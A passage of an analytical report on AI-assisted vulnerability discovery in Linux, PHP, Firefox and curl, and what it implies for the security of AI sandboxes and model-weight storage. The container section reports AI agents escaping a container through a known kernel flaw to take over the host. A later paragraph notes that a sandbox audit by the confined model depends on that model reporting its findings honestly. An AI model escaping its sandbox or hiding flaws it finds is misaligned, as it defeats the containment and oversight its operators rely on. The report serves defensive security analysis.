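An estimate can also be too high if the searchers tend to search different parts of a program. Timothée Chauvin points out in *Vulnerabilities and exploits* that attackers concentrate on parts that they know defenders have not fuzzed. If only 4 flaws were on both lists in the example, the formula would give a total of 300. The program might have far fewer, but the attacker would still keep 26 of their 30 flaws.

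An AI company that wants a useful estimate should therefore choose searchers that work as differently as possible, such as models from competing developers, a fuzzer and a team of people. If it ran the same model twice, it would learn mostly about the flaws that model finds easily.

### Daily duplicates at the Linux kernel

The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has a private mailing list for reports of security flaws. In April 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Willy Tarreau, a developer who handles these reports, on how they had changed. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. This rose to about ten a week over the following year, but the extra reports were worthless AI output. From the start of 2026, the list received five to ten a day, and most were correct. It also began to receive duplicates every day from people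 using the same or slightly different tools, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

The increase in reports could have produced these duplicates by itself, so they don't show that searchers are running out of different flaws to find. The number of pairs of reports that might match grows with the square of the number of reports. An increase from 2.5 reports a week to 7.5 a day means 21 times as many reports and about 440 times as many pairs. If the list now gets one duplicate a day, the old volume would have produced about one every 14 months, even with the same number of flaws in the kernel.

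One duplicate a day would be between 10% and 20% of all reports, close to the rate Herr and colleagues found for browsers and phones before people used AI to search for flaws. Tarreau did not give a count, so the true share may be higher.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development, later complained that AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable". People were finding the same bugs with the same tools, and developers spent their time forwarding reports or explaining that someone had fixed the problem weeks before. According to the kernel's new documentation, which Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* also quotes, several researchers often find such a bug on the same day.

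Duplicate finds on the same day suggest a common cause, perhaps a new model or tool that many people try at once. A steady rise in the number of reports would instead spread duplicates over weeks. Searchers with the same habits would be expected to produce same-day finds. Many of the duplicates may not concern security, since most reports to the list describe ordinary bugs, according to the documentation.

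The kernel developers responded by treating bugs found with AI as public. Torvalds reasoned that if one person has found a bug with an AI tool, someone else probably has too. Keeping the report on a private list then protects nobody, and it leads to more duplicates because reporters cannot see what others have sent. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the programming language Go, similarly argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that secrecy matters much less once attackers can ask their own models to find the same flaws.

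This amounts to saying that the chance of rediscovery in Rescorla's formula is now close to one. The kernel's experience shows that people who report flaws often find the same ones, but it does not show that attackers find them too, since attackers do not send reports to the list. If attackers have missed a flaw, the new rule lets them read about it before a fix exists. Anyone who runs a sandbox on Linux may have to respond just as quickly.

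### One PHP flaw and three reports

By some estimates, about 70% of websites run on the programming language PHP. On October 21, 2026, its developers published fixes for two critical flaws that could let an outsider run programs on a web server. Several searchers had missed one of these flaws before finding it at almost the same time.

The security company Calif began auditing PHP on July 30 through an OpenAI program that helps open-source projects find flaws. According to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a Calif researcher reported a flaw on August 11, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The security company Wiz reported another way to attack it on August 24, and OpenAI reported more on September 18. Three parties therefore reported the problem within two weeks.

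It is less certain that these were three independent discoveries. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, writes that Calif found the flaws and that OpenAI and Wiz later verified them. Calif was working at OpenAI's invitation, in a program that gave projects access to OpenAI's restricted security models. Two teams searching the same target with the same models should get overlapping results.

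Others had found the problem before them. Calif's *php2shell* (2026) traces it to a 2020 bug report that had seemed harmless. In 2024, a PHP developer noticed it again while fixing an issue from an outside audit. But nobody could demonstrate an attack, and the PHP Foundation admits that work on a fix stalled for months while the security team disagreed over how to proceed. The earlier discoveries did not help PHP's users until someone showed how serious the flaw was.

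Earlier AI scans had also had a chance to find the flaw. The foundation had arranged a scan of PHP with Anthropic's Mythos earlier in 2026, and Calif says it did not expect to find anything critical because every lab had already audited PHP extensively with AI. Calif found a critical flaw within days, after asking questions inspired by a related flaw that researcher Stefan Esser had found in 2004.

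If several of those earlier audits had found much the same flaws, a capture-recapture estimate in July could have suggested that PHP had few serious ones left. The estimate would have missed a problem that several people found within two weeks once they asked a different question or had better models. Duplicates can therefore be common in a program that still has important flaws, because tools that find the same flaws may also miss the same ones.

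Attackers may also have found one of the flaws on their own. Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to October 17. Identifiers for the flaws began circulating online only on October 20. Someone may instead have told the attackers about the flaw earlier, which would not count as rediscovery. In either case, the weeks of secrecy had failed to protect some PHP users.

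In November a related flaw revived the same line of attack, as Arghire reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026). This also shows why rediscoveries are hard to count. Reports with one underlying cause may look like duplicates, but a fix that stops one attack can leave a related one possible. If researchers count closely related flaws as one, they will record more overlap and estimate that fewer flaws remain.

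### From sparse to dense search

Chauvin takes a more optimistic view of what AI is changing. For most of computing's history, neither attackers nor defenders had time to examine more than a small part of the world's software. He compares this to sparse sampling, in which two people each take a few items from a very large pile and rarely pick the same one. This benefits attackers because they can use the flaws they find unless defenders have found them too.

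Chauvin thinks fuzzing did not change this much, because setting it up for each program takes skilled work, so many important programs have large parts that no fuzzer reaches. AI can read almost any code with little preparation, so defenders can begin to sample densely and find most of the flaws. In the limit, attackers would have no zero-days left. He expects the effect to be even stronger when developers run the same search before releasing new code.

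His guess of 70–80% for Mythos Preview and earlier tools would put the code they reviewed well into the dense range. He argues that many of these programs had never had a thorough security review. He thinks severe flaws are easy to spot, except for certain memory errors, flaws that depend on the timing of events, and weaknesses in cryptographic protocols. He is least sure how many of the cryptographic weaknesses remain.

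Even if the guess is right, attackers would still have some flaws left to use. If defenders find 75% of severe flaws, the middle of the range, an attacker who has independently found 10 would keep 2.5 of them on average, with about a 6% chance of keeping none. Defenders would have to find about 93% of the flaws to raise that chance to one half. This is a demanding standard for software that protects something as valuable as model weights, although the attacker may need several flaws to get through.

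If both sides use the same AI model, however, Chauvin expects them to find many of the same flaws, which he considers good for defense. As with Böhme and Falk's fuzzers, the similarity that makes a capture-recapture estimate unreliable can also protect the defender, but only against attackers who search in the same way.

Kernel developers have some hope that they are clearing a long backlog of bugs. *Significant raise of reports* (rgmoore, 2026), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, quotes Tarreau's suspicion that people are reporting bugs faster than developers write them. rgmoore adds that this will work only if developers examine new code just as closely before accepting it. Valsorda expects the present flood of reports to continue at least as long as models keep improving. If each improvement exposes another group of flaws, earlier models will have found a smaller percentage of the total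 than it seemed.

The potential attacker in a sandbox is often a model that the developer already has. The developer can ask that model to audit the sandbox before confining it there. The audit should reveal the same flaws that the model would find as an attacker, provided that the model reports what it finds. A thief who wants the weights may use a different model or a human team with its own methods, so an audit of the weight storage by the developer's model gives less assurance.

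## Firefox and curl after AI audits

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude models searched for flaws in two open-source projects whose developers had tested them heavily for years. The models found hundreds in the web browser Firefox. In curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks, the first scan with Claude Mythos Preview found one. By autumn, however, curl was also setting records for vulnerabilities, so the first scan had not shown that curl had almost no flaws left.

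### From 22 flaws to 423

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed an average of 21.5 security flaws a month in 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Early in 2026, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to search the browser for bugs and sent Mozilla 112 reports. Mozilla confirmed 22 vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*, and fixed them in Firefox 148. Mozilla then tried an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities found in that first trial.

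Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws across its April releases. It explained the total the next month in a post, *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

| How the flaw came to light | Fixed in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's own search system | about 37 |
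| Fuzzing and other older methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

The last two rows add up to about 78, more than three times the monthly average for 2025. Some outside reporters probably used AI too. Even so, Mythos Preview accounts for nearly three quarters of the April fixes.

Mozilla's earlier AI audits, with models such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, raised too many false alarms. The newer system asks the model to demonstrate each suspected bug by writing a test that makes the browser fail, then runs the test. This filters out most reports that are plausible but wrong. Mozilla ran many searches in parallel on temporary virtual machines, each assigned to one file. Its staff then removed duplicates, rated the findings, and wrote and reviewed the fixes. More than 100 people contributed code.

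A failing test proves that the code has a bug, but not that an attacker could exploit it. Mozilla usually does not try to build a working attack. If a failure has the typical signs of a memory error, Mozilla assumes that someone could exploit the bug with enough effort, and spends the time it saves on finding more bugs.

By these rules, Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means ordinary browsing could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate, because the victim would have to do something unusual, and 11 were low. Mozilla does not say how many of the 180 would have been enough for an attack on their own. It says most such flaws are not, because Firefox handles each website in a sandboxed process. An attacker usually needs one flaw to take over that process and another to escape the sandbox. Mozilla fixes moderate and low flaws partly as an extra layer of defense, so their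 total, 91, is the closest available count of hardening fixes.

That reassurance applies less well to AI sandboxes. Mozilla's system looks for sandbox escapes on the assumption that the attacker already controls the sandboxed process. An AI agent starts in that position, so a sandbox escape that would be half of an attack on Firefox could be a complete attack on an AI sandbox built in a similar way.

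In earlier years, outside researchers had reported several sandbox escapes of one kind. Mozilla responded by changing the browser's design to rule out the whole kind, rather than fixing each flaw separately. The logs record many failed attempts by the models to use that route in 2026. A design change like this also removes flaws that nobody has discovered yet, which fixing known flaws can't do.

### Mozilla's claim that defects are finite

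Mozilla announced the 271 fixes in a blog post, "The zero-days are numbered". In the post, Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argued that defects are finite and that defenders can "finally find them all". Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) quotes Mozilla's remark that many other teams were now feeling the same vertigo it had felt.

It's hard to dispute that a particular version of Firefox has a finite number of flaws. The more important claim is that defenders can find all of them. Mozilla supports this by observing that an elite human researcher could have found any of the 271 flaws. This is essentially Chauvin's argument that a dense search leaves attackers with little to use.

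Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that AI tools find new instances of familiar errors but have not yet reported a new kind. This fits Mozilla's view that the backlog of bugs is large but limited.

But both observations concern only flaws that models found. The 271 don't include flaws that were too subtle for Mythos Preview, so we can't tell from them how many such flaws there are or how difficult they would be for a person to find. Later versions of Firefox will also contain new code, which could introduce more flaws. Mozilla planned to have its system check each change as developers add it, so that fewer new flaws would get in. In May, Mozilla was still optimistic but wrote that it had not yet found all the latent bugs.

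The number of Firefox fixes was still far above the 2025 level in the autumn, which suggests that the April audit had not removed most of the browser's flaws. Mozilla fixed 76 vulnerabilities in an update at the end of September (Antipov, 2026, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*). Firefox 159, released on October 27, fixed 167, of which 108 were high severity, 52 moderate and 7 low (Security NEXT, 2026, *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*).

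These numbers are tricky to compare with earlier ones because Mozilla changed how it reports flaws. It used to group those found by its own staff, and three CVE records for Firefox 150 covered 316 of them. Mozilla now publishes a separate advisory for each memory-safety flaw found internally, according to *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026). Comparing CVE records would therefore show a huge increase that did not happen. Counting individual flaws is fairer, and by that measure Firefox 159 had about half as many as the 316 in Firefox 150. But Mozilla had also switched to faster releases in September, so each release now covers less time.

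The 167 fixes in that release are nearly eight times the monthly average for 2025. A browser that had almost run out of flaws in April would not have needed so many, but this does not refute Holley's longer-term claim. In the invented system with the tenfold search, people would still find flaws at more than four times the long-run rate after six months. Firefox may be partway through a similar boom. Two autumn releases are too few to show whether the monthly total is falling, or how fast.

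In November, OpenAI said that its GPT-6 Cyber model had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Mozilla had by then been searching with AI for about nine months, but it chose which parts of the code to search. Some of the 81 may be in files it had not yet scanned, or in recent code, so they do not contradict Chauvin's guess that AI had found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. They do show that another company could still find dozens of flaws in a heavily audited program. To estimate how many remain using capture-recapture, we would also need to know how many of GPT-6 Cyber's finds Mozilla already knew about.

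### One finding in curl

curl has about 176,000 lines of code, which makes it tiny compared with a browser. But it is extremely widespread, and Stenberg estimates that its library runs in thirty billion installations. A program that downloads files or calls an online service often uses it, so it is the kind of component that can easily end up inside a sandbox or on a server that holds model weights.

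Three other AI tools, from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had examined curl before Mythos did. Over eight to ten months, their findings led to 200 to 300 bug fixes and probably a dozen or more CVE records. Fuzzers and conventional code analyzers had been running on curl for years.

The first Mythos report, which Stenberg received on May 6, 2026, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Of the other four, three were false alarms about documented behavior and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been mostly marketing, because he saw no sign that it was much better than earlier tools.

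He did not conclude that curl was free of flaws. More reports arrived while he was writing the post, and he hoped for repeated scans with Mythos and other models until they stopped finding anything.

The results for Firefox and curl differed for several reasons besides the number of flaws in each program. Other AI tools had already removed many of curl's easier-to-find flaws. Mozilla's system used many parallel runs and tests that made the browser fail. In the May scan of curl, which someone outside the project ran, Mythos read the source code and then reread it to check the possible flaws it had found. The same model can therefore be much less effective at auditing one project than another, depending on how people use it.

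The projects also have different standards for what counts as a vulnerability. Mozilla gives memory errors a high severity rating without showing that anyone could exploit them, while curl's team dismisses many real mistakes as "just a bug". Curl would probably have more vulnerabilities under Mozilla's rules, and Firefox fewer under curl's. Following each project over time is safer than comparing their totals.

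### A record year for curl

On October 7, Stenberg announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities. When curl 8.23.0 came out a week later, it fixed 24, a record for the project. The table below uses the figures he publishes with each release. The last two columns adjust for the length of each release cycle.

| Release in 2026 | Days since previous release | Vulnerabilities fixed | Vulnerabilities per 30 days | All bug fixes per day |
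|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 63 | 6 | 2.9 | 6.2 |
| March | 63 | 4 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| April | 49 | 8 | 4.9 | 5.8 |
| June | 56 | 18 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
| September | 70 | 9 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| October | 42 | 24 | 17.1 | 6.7 |

The dip in September and the peak in October partly reflect timing. Stenberg explains that curl's maintainers were exhausted and accepted no vulnerability reports in July, so some researchers probably held theirs back. The two releases together fixed 33 vulnerabilities in 112 days, or 8.8 per 30 days. That is close to the rate in June, so the rate of discovery since the spring has been high but fairly steady.

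One of the 24 was more serious than any vulnerability curl had published since 2023. It was a memory error in the code for HTTP/2, a protocol that browsers and servers use to exchange web pages. Stenberg rated it high severity but not critical, because he thinks a successful attack is very difficult and a crash much more likely. Programmez!'s *curl 8.23.0* (2026) lists the affected versions as 8.12.0 to 8.22.0, so the flaw was already in the code when Mythos examined it in May. According to the May report, that examination covered the HTTP/2 code and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities at all.

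Anthropic found the flaw in September with OSS Scanner, a new service that repeatedly searches important open-source projects. Anthropic does not say which model the scanner uses. It may have found the flaw because it used a stronger model or a better search method, or simply because this was another attempt.

AISLE found most of the others. It says that it improved its product in late summer and that its new audit accounted for 18 of the 24. The company has an interest in advertising this, but Stenberg confirms its total of 35 CVE records over about a year. AISLE had therefore found 17 before the October release and 18 in that release alone, so the yield of its searches had not declined even though it was searching mostly the same code.

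curl fixed 33 vulnerabilities in September and October. If only half of them were in the code in May, the May scan would have found 1 of about 17 vulnerabilities, or 6%. Assuming half is cautious, because vulnerabilities in open-source projects usually survive for years.

If a scan has a 6% chance of finding each of a program's 17 flaws, it will find nothing about 35% of the time. The scan in May could easily have come back clean even with all those flaws in the code. It would have had a 94% chance of missing any particular flaw, such as the one in HTTP/2.

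Ten clean scans in a row would be much stronger evidence, since the chance of that would be about 3 in 100,000 if there were 17 such flaws. But they would be evidence only about flaws the model can find.

Stenberg more than once underestimated how many vulnerabilities curl would publish in 2026. In April he expected close to 50, and in late May the project's estimate was 55. By September 18, curl had published 45 and had at least 20 more waiting to be published, according to his newsletter, *Daniel's week*. In early December, he had another 19 ready for a release on December 9. If all 19 are published, the total for 2026 will be 88, compared with 170 in all earlier years combined.

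### Stenberg's test for approaching zero

Stenberg had already asked in April how a project would know it was running out of bugs. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), he proposed looking at two trends.

One measure is the age of newly found vulnerabilities. If tools can find nearly everything, old flaws should run out, and new reports should concern only recent mistakes. The other is the number of bug fixes, which should fall rapidly once most bugs are gone. Neither measure had started to fall for curl, so he concluded that the project was not close to zero bugs. He admitted that one project is a weak basis for statistics, and that the number of fixes may rise before it falls.

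The age test is useful partly because it does not depend directly on how many people are searching. A large group and a small one would both find mostly young flaws in a program with few old ones left. But the test is slow to show whether a search is working. In the invented system with the tenfold search, 88% of the flaws that people find in the first year were there before the search sped up, compared with 38% in the second year and 7% in the third. Stenberg was looking at the first few months, when most reports would be of old flaws even if the search were going to succeed.

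His graph was also slow to show changes because it plotted the average and median age of all the vulnerabilities curl had published. In April, those from 2026 made up less than a tenth of the total. Plotting each year's finds separately would show a change sooner.

Old flaws kept turning up after April. SecurityWeek (2026) reported that AISLE's tool had found one that had been in curl for about 25 years. The HTTP/2 flaw dates only from version 8.12.0, released in early 2025. A project working through its backlog will find both old and recent flaws, so these two examples are inconclusive.

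The rate of bug fixes has not fallen either. In October it reached 6.7 a day, the highest of the year. But this rate also depends on how much work people put in. In 2026, curl merged code from more than 200 people, more than in any previous year, and many of them used AI.

Even a project with no serious flaws left might fail this part of the test. Stenberg complains that AI tools try strange combinations of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, and that no real user would run into most of the resulting bugs. There are so many combinations that the tools may keep finding such bugs for years. For a company that wants to protect model weights, the trend in serious vulnerabilities matters more than the trend in bugs overall.

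The curl project eliminated some flaws without having to find them, by removing several old features during 2026. One was support for SMB, a protocol for sharing files, which the project removed after fixing a vulnerability in that code in March. Any other flaws in the SMB code are gone from new versions, an effect represented by the term χ in Faghani's equation. The next audit will also have less code to cover.

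### Repeated scans in November and December

After Anthropic's scanner found the HTTP/2 flaw, curl joined the service in late October. The first results arrived on November 5 and contained 45 supposed vulnerabilities, one of medium severity and 44 of low. The scanner also reported 23 ordinary bugs.

In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team judged five of the 45 findings (11%) to be vulnerabilities by curl's standards, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, so 41 findings led to something worth fixing. Three were not bugs. The last had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

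Five more flaws is a rise from the single low-severity one in May, but it looks like a sharp fall from the 24 in October, and none of the five was serious. Other searchers also found less for a while. In the week before November 21, curl received eight new reports, and Stenberg writes that the team confirmed none of them as a vulnerability.

This could be an early sign that curl has fewer serious flaws left to find, but other explanations are less encouraging. The team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so it would have confirmed more than five under its earlier rules. Serious flaws in curl are also rare. Only one of the 69 vulnerabilities published from January to October was rated high. If that proportion still holds, five confirmed flaws would include no serious one about 93% of the time.

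The scanner reported another 25 findings in early December and rated them all low severity. curl's maintainers put them aside until after the December release. If the team confirms only two or three, and later batches bring even fewer, that will be stronger evidence of depletion than any single scan could provide.

How strong this evidence becomes will depend on details curl does not control. As far as Stenberg knows, Anthropic doesn't say how often it rescans a project or whether it has changed the model between scans. The best news would be a yield that kept falling after a switch to a stronger model. In October, AISLE's improved tool found more flaws in code that AISLE had already searched, which is a reason to wait for such a switch.

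Stenberg may not wait that long. Each batch takes his team days of work, and he has said that curl might leave the program if the findings remain so trivial. Leaving would be understandable for a project run largely by volunteers, but it would end the series of scans just as it was becoming informative. An AI company that owns its sandbox code can avoid this by paying people to check the results and using the same standard for a vulnerability in every scan.

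## The Linux kernel and the public record of 2026

Many AI sandboxes depend on the Linux kernel, which no AI company owns. The kernel gives programs access to memory, files and the network, and isolates the programs from each other. An AI company can search the kernel for flaws as thoroughly as it likes, but the kernel's maintainers decide when a fix goes into the official version.

### Containers, virtual machines and the shared kernel

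Developers often run agents in containers. An ordinary container gives a program its own view of files and the network, but the program still uses the kernel of the host machine. An agent that takes control of this kernel can leave the container and reach everything else on the host. A kernel flaw can therefore make a sandbox insecure even if its builders made no mistakes.

According to SecurityWeek, AI agents have already escaped a container by noticing that the host's kernel had a recently published vulnerability and using it to gain full control of the host. Because the flaw was already public, a better search for unknown flaws would not have stopped them, but updating the kernel promptly might have.

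A virtual machine is usually a stronger barrier because it has its own kernel. An agent that takes control of that kernel still has to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and shares the hardware among them. The hypervisor exposes far fewer functions to attack than a full kernel does. On many Linux hosts, though, part of the hypervisor belongs to the host's kernel, so flaws there can still weaken the barrier.

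Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, sorted 481 kernel vulnerabilities from the first weeks of July by severity and exposure. None was an industry-wide emergency, but one let a virtual machine take full control of its host on systems that use a particular AMD security feature. Only one such flaw among 481 is fairly good news for virtual machines. The findings on the other flaws are less reassuring for AI sandboxes than for most companies, because many kernel flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine, and an agent in a container can do that from the start.

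### OpenAI's search of the kernel

In October 2026, OpenAI used its GPT-6 Cyber model in an automated search for local privilege escalation vulnerabilities, which let someone with a limited account become root, the administrator who controls the whole machine. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, describes how some agents looked for possible flaws and later stages checked them, tested whether an attack would work and wrote fixes.

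The search produced 2,308 possible flaws and reproduced 1,724 of them on isolated machines, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). The agents built 1,169 working attacks. OpenAI grouped these by underlying flaw, which left 948 distinct vulnerabilities. The test machines ran a standard version of Linux with its usual protections turned on.

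OpenAI had run a similar search in July with an older model.

| | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Cyber |
| Distinct privilege escalation flaws | 166 | 948 |
| Cost of running the model | $513,690 | about $1.21 million |
| Cost per flaw | about $3,100 | about $1,280 |

The cost of finding each flaw fell by more than half between July and October, despite three more months of fixes. It should have risen if such flaws had been running out. Even if the October search found every flaw from July again, the older model had found only 166 of 948, or 18%. The true share could be a little higher if developers added many flaws between the two searches, or lower if the October search also missed some.

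Anyone who judged the kernel by the July results would therefore have underestimated the number of flaws severalfold. The larger budget probably explains only part of the difference. In Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments, doubling the effort added a roughly constant number of flaws, while here 2.4 times the spending yielded almost six times as many. A stronger model seems the more likely reason, though OpenAI may also have improved the software around it.

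Not all 948 flaws would let an agent out of a container. OpenAI's test attacks started from an ordinary user account, and an operator can block a container from using many of the kernel functions available to such an account. An operator can also build a kernel without functions that the machine doesn't need. Lbath and colleagues cite an experiment in which this cut the kernel's attack surface by 50% to 85%. If flaws were spread evenly over that surface, between about 140 and 470 of the 948 would remain. That is still far too many for a sandbox that relies on the kernel alone, but the operator doesn't need to find any flaws to achieve this reduction.

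### A program of 43 million lines

In July 2026, Linux 7.2 had more than 43 million lines of code, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *More than 43 Million Lines of Code in Linux Kernel 7.2* (2026). That is about 240 times as many as curl. No machine uses all of it. The driver for AMD graphics chips alone has nearly 6.4 million lines, which a server without such a chip doesn't need.

The kernel also changes quickly. Each release begins with a merge window, about two weeks in which the maintainers accept new features. Alden (2026), in *The first half of the 7.0 merge window*, counted 7,695 accepted changes partway through the window for Linux 7.0. LWN reported that even the unusually quiet window for version 6.14 changed about half a million lines.

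Developers also delete old code. Linux Pro Magazine mentions that they removed two unused drivers, one for a speech synthesizer card from the early 1990s and one for an industrial network. But the kernel kept growing, and deleting unused drivers does little to protect an AI company, whose servers probably never loaded them.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, said in March that the rise in useful AI bug reports was not slowing (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs*). He later presented a chart of the results, in which the number of kernel vulnerabilities with a CVE record stayed around 500 per release from version 6.9 to 6.19, then climbed to nearly 2,000 (TechSpot, 2026).

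These figures allow a rough estimate of how long it might take to clear the kernel's old flaws. In the stock-and-flow model, a steady 500 finds per release suggests that developers were adding about 500 flaws per release. With a release every nine or ten weeks, that would be about 2,700 flaws a year. If the average flaw survived for four years, as Alexopoulos and colleagues found across open-source projects, the kernel held about 11,000 undiscovered flaws before the surge.

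With 2,000 flaws found and 500 added per release, the stock would fall by 1,500 each time and run out after about seven releases, or 16 months. The remaining flaws would almost certainly become harder to find, so the real time should be longer. The estimate also assumes that the stock was stable before 2026. If developers had been adding flaws faster than people found them, as Alexopoulos and colleagues suspect, the starting stock was larger. The estimate also leaves out any flaws too subtle for earlier searchers to have found.

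Fewer new flaws would shorten the wait. An AI tool called Sashiko now reviews every patch that developers send to the kernel's mailing list. Torvalds says its reviews are sometimes poor but quite often find real problems, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt*. According to a reader's comment on LWN (2026), Andrew Morton wants to make this review compulsory for the kernel's memory management code, which he maintains. If Sashiko caught half of the new flaws, the kernel would gain 250 per release instead of 500. At the same rate of discovery, the stock would run out in a little over six releases instead of seven. The stock would later settle at half its former level, which would be the more important benefit.

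### What the CVE records show

CVE records also increased outside the kernel in 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 records published from January to October, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly number rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Records increased for every class of vulnerability.

The new findings were also more severe on average. The share of records rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. The share also rose within the same issuers and the same classes of flaw, so a change in the mix of issuers or flaws does not explain the increase.

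Reports of severe flaws at least ten years old also rose, reaching 6 to 11 times the 2025 monthly rate between July and October. One of the year's older finds was a 23-year-old Linux vulnerability, which Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, discovered with the coding agent Claude Code (*Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*).

Most of the increase in reports of old flaws came from the increase in reports of all kinds. Among flaws whose age researchers could determine, the share that were old rose by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The ages also cover a small and uneven part of the world's software. Lbath and colleagues could date most of the kernel's records, but only 2% to 3% of other records.

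These records show no sign of depletion, but this is weak evidence because the search was still speeding up in October. The records would be more informative if the search effort stayed level for a year.

It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to AI. Records that name an AI system as the finder grew from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026, but that is only about 2.5% of the 2026 records. Most records name no tool, so the true share is probably much higher, though Lbath and colleagues do not estimate it.

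Public records from the first ten months of 2026 offer some indirect evidence that AI has made bug hunting accessible to more people. They credit 10,326 different finders, compared with 3,987 a year earlier, and 70% of the credits went to people or groups who had never received one before. The share of newcomers had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025.

The kernel project could eventually provide better data, because it asks contributors to label changes they made with AI help. TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked* points out that anyone could count these labels. The count would miss some bugs found with AI, though, because someone who writes a fix by hand after a colleague's AI tool found the flaw may see no reason to add the label.

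Some of the increase may also come from changes in record keeping. Two thirds of the increase came from six organizations that issue CVE records, including Microsoft, GitHub and the kernel project. Records that software makers issued for their own products rose 2.8 times, while those from third parties, such as researchers and reward programs, rose 1.6 times. Lbath and colleagues conclude that code owners have gained the most from AI searches so far. That is plausible, but some owners may also have started to publish flaws they used to fix quietly or report in groups, as Mozilla did.

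### Reports that wait for a fix

The surge has not visibly slowed fixes under coordinated disclosure, where the finder gives the software's maker a set period before publishing the details. The Zero Day Initiative's median stayed between 96 and 119 days through 2026. Google fixed Chrome bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, down from 50 days from 2020 to 2023. Reports that named an AI system took 16 to 26 days.

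The Zero Day Initiative's median is not a very sensitive measure, however. The program publishes a flaw after 120 days whether or not a fix is ready, so many companies probably work to that deadline. The median covers only flaws that companies fixed, and none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. The median rose to 148 days in the most recent quarter, but it is based on only 28 fixes.

A larger change might show up in the reported vulnerabilities that nobody has fixed. Lbath and colleagues compared programs that deliver vulnerability reports in different ways.

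| Program | Reports | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 16,952 | 71% |
| Project Zero, 2019–2021 | 376 | 351 | 93% |
| Big Sleep | 87 | 82 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain | 62 | 36 | 58% |
| syzbot, within 90 days | 8,387 | 2,168 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 506 | 24% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 464 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 165 | 5% |
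| XBOW | 1,060 | 130 | 12% |

Project Zero is a team of security researchers at Google, while Big Sleep and FuzzingBrain are AI systems. All three send small numbers of carefully selected reports, and maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of them. The last five rows cover programs that send reports in bulk to outside maintainers, who fixed 5% to 26% of them.

OSS-Fuzz and syzbot make the most useful comparison because both rely on fuzzing and both figures cover the first 90 days. Open-source projects that have made OSS-Fuzz part of their routine fixed 71% of its findings. syzbot tests the Linux kernel and sends its reports to the maintainers, who fixed 26%. The kernel is harder to maintain than most of the projects in OSS-Fuzz, which also partly explains the gap. Both sets of figures date from before AI searches became common, so the neglect of bulk reports is an older problem, and AI has mainly made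 such reports easier to send.

Anthropic's figures show how large the backlog can get. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program to help them secure important software. It said then that over 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. By early November, the company had sent outside maintainers 5,087 reports, and they had fixed 629, or 12%.

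False alarms don't explain why so few had fixes. By May, independent security firms had checked 1,752 of Mythos Preview's findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. Maintainers fixed 25% of the reports that a firm had reviewed first and 5% of the others. Reviewed reports may be easier to act on, but Anthropic may also have chosen the more serious findings for review, or sent the others more recently. The table isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

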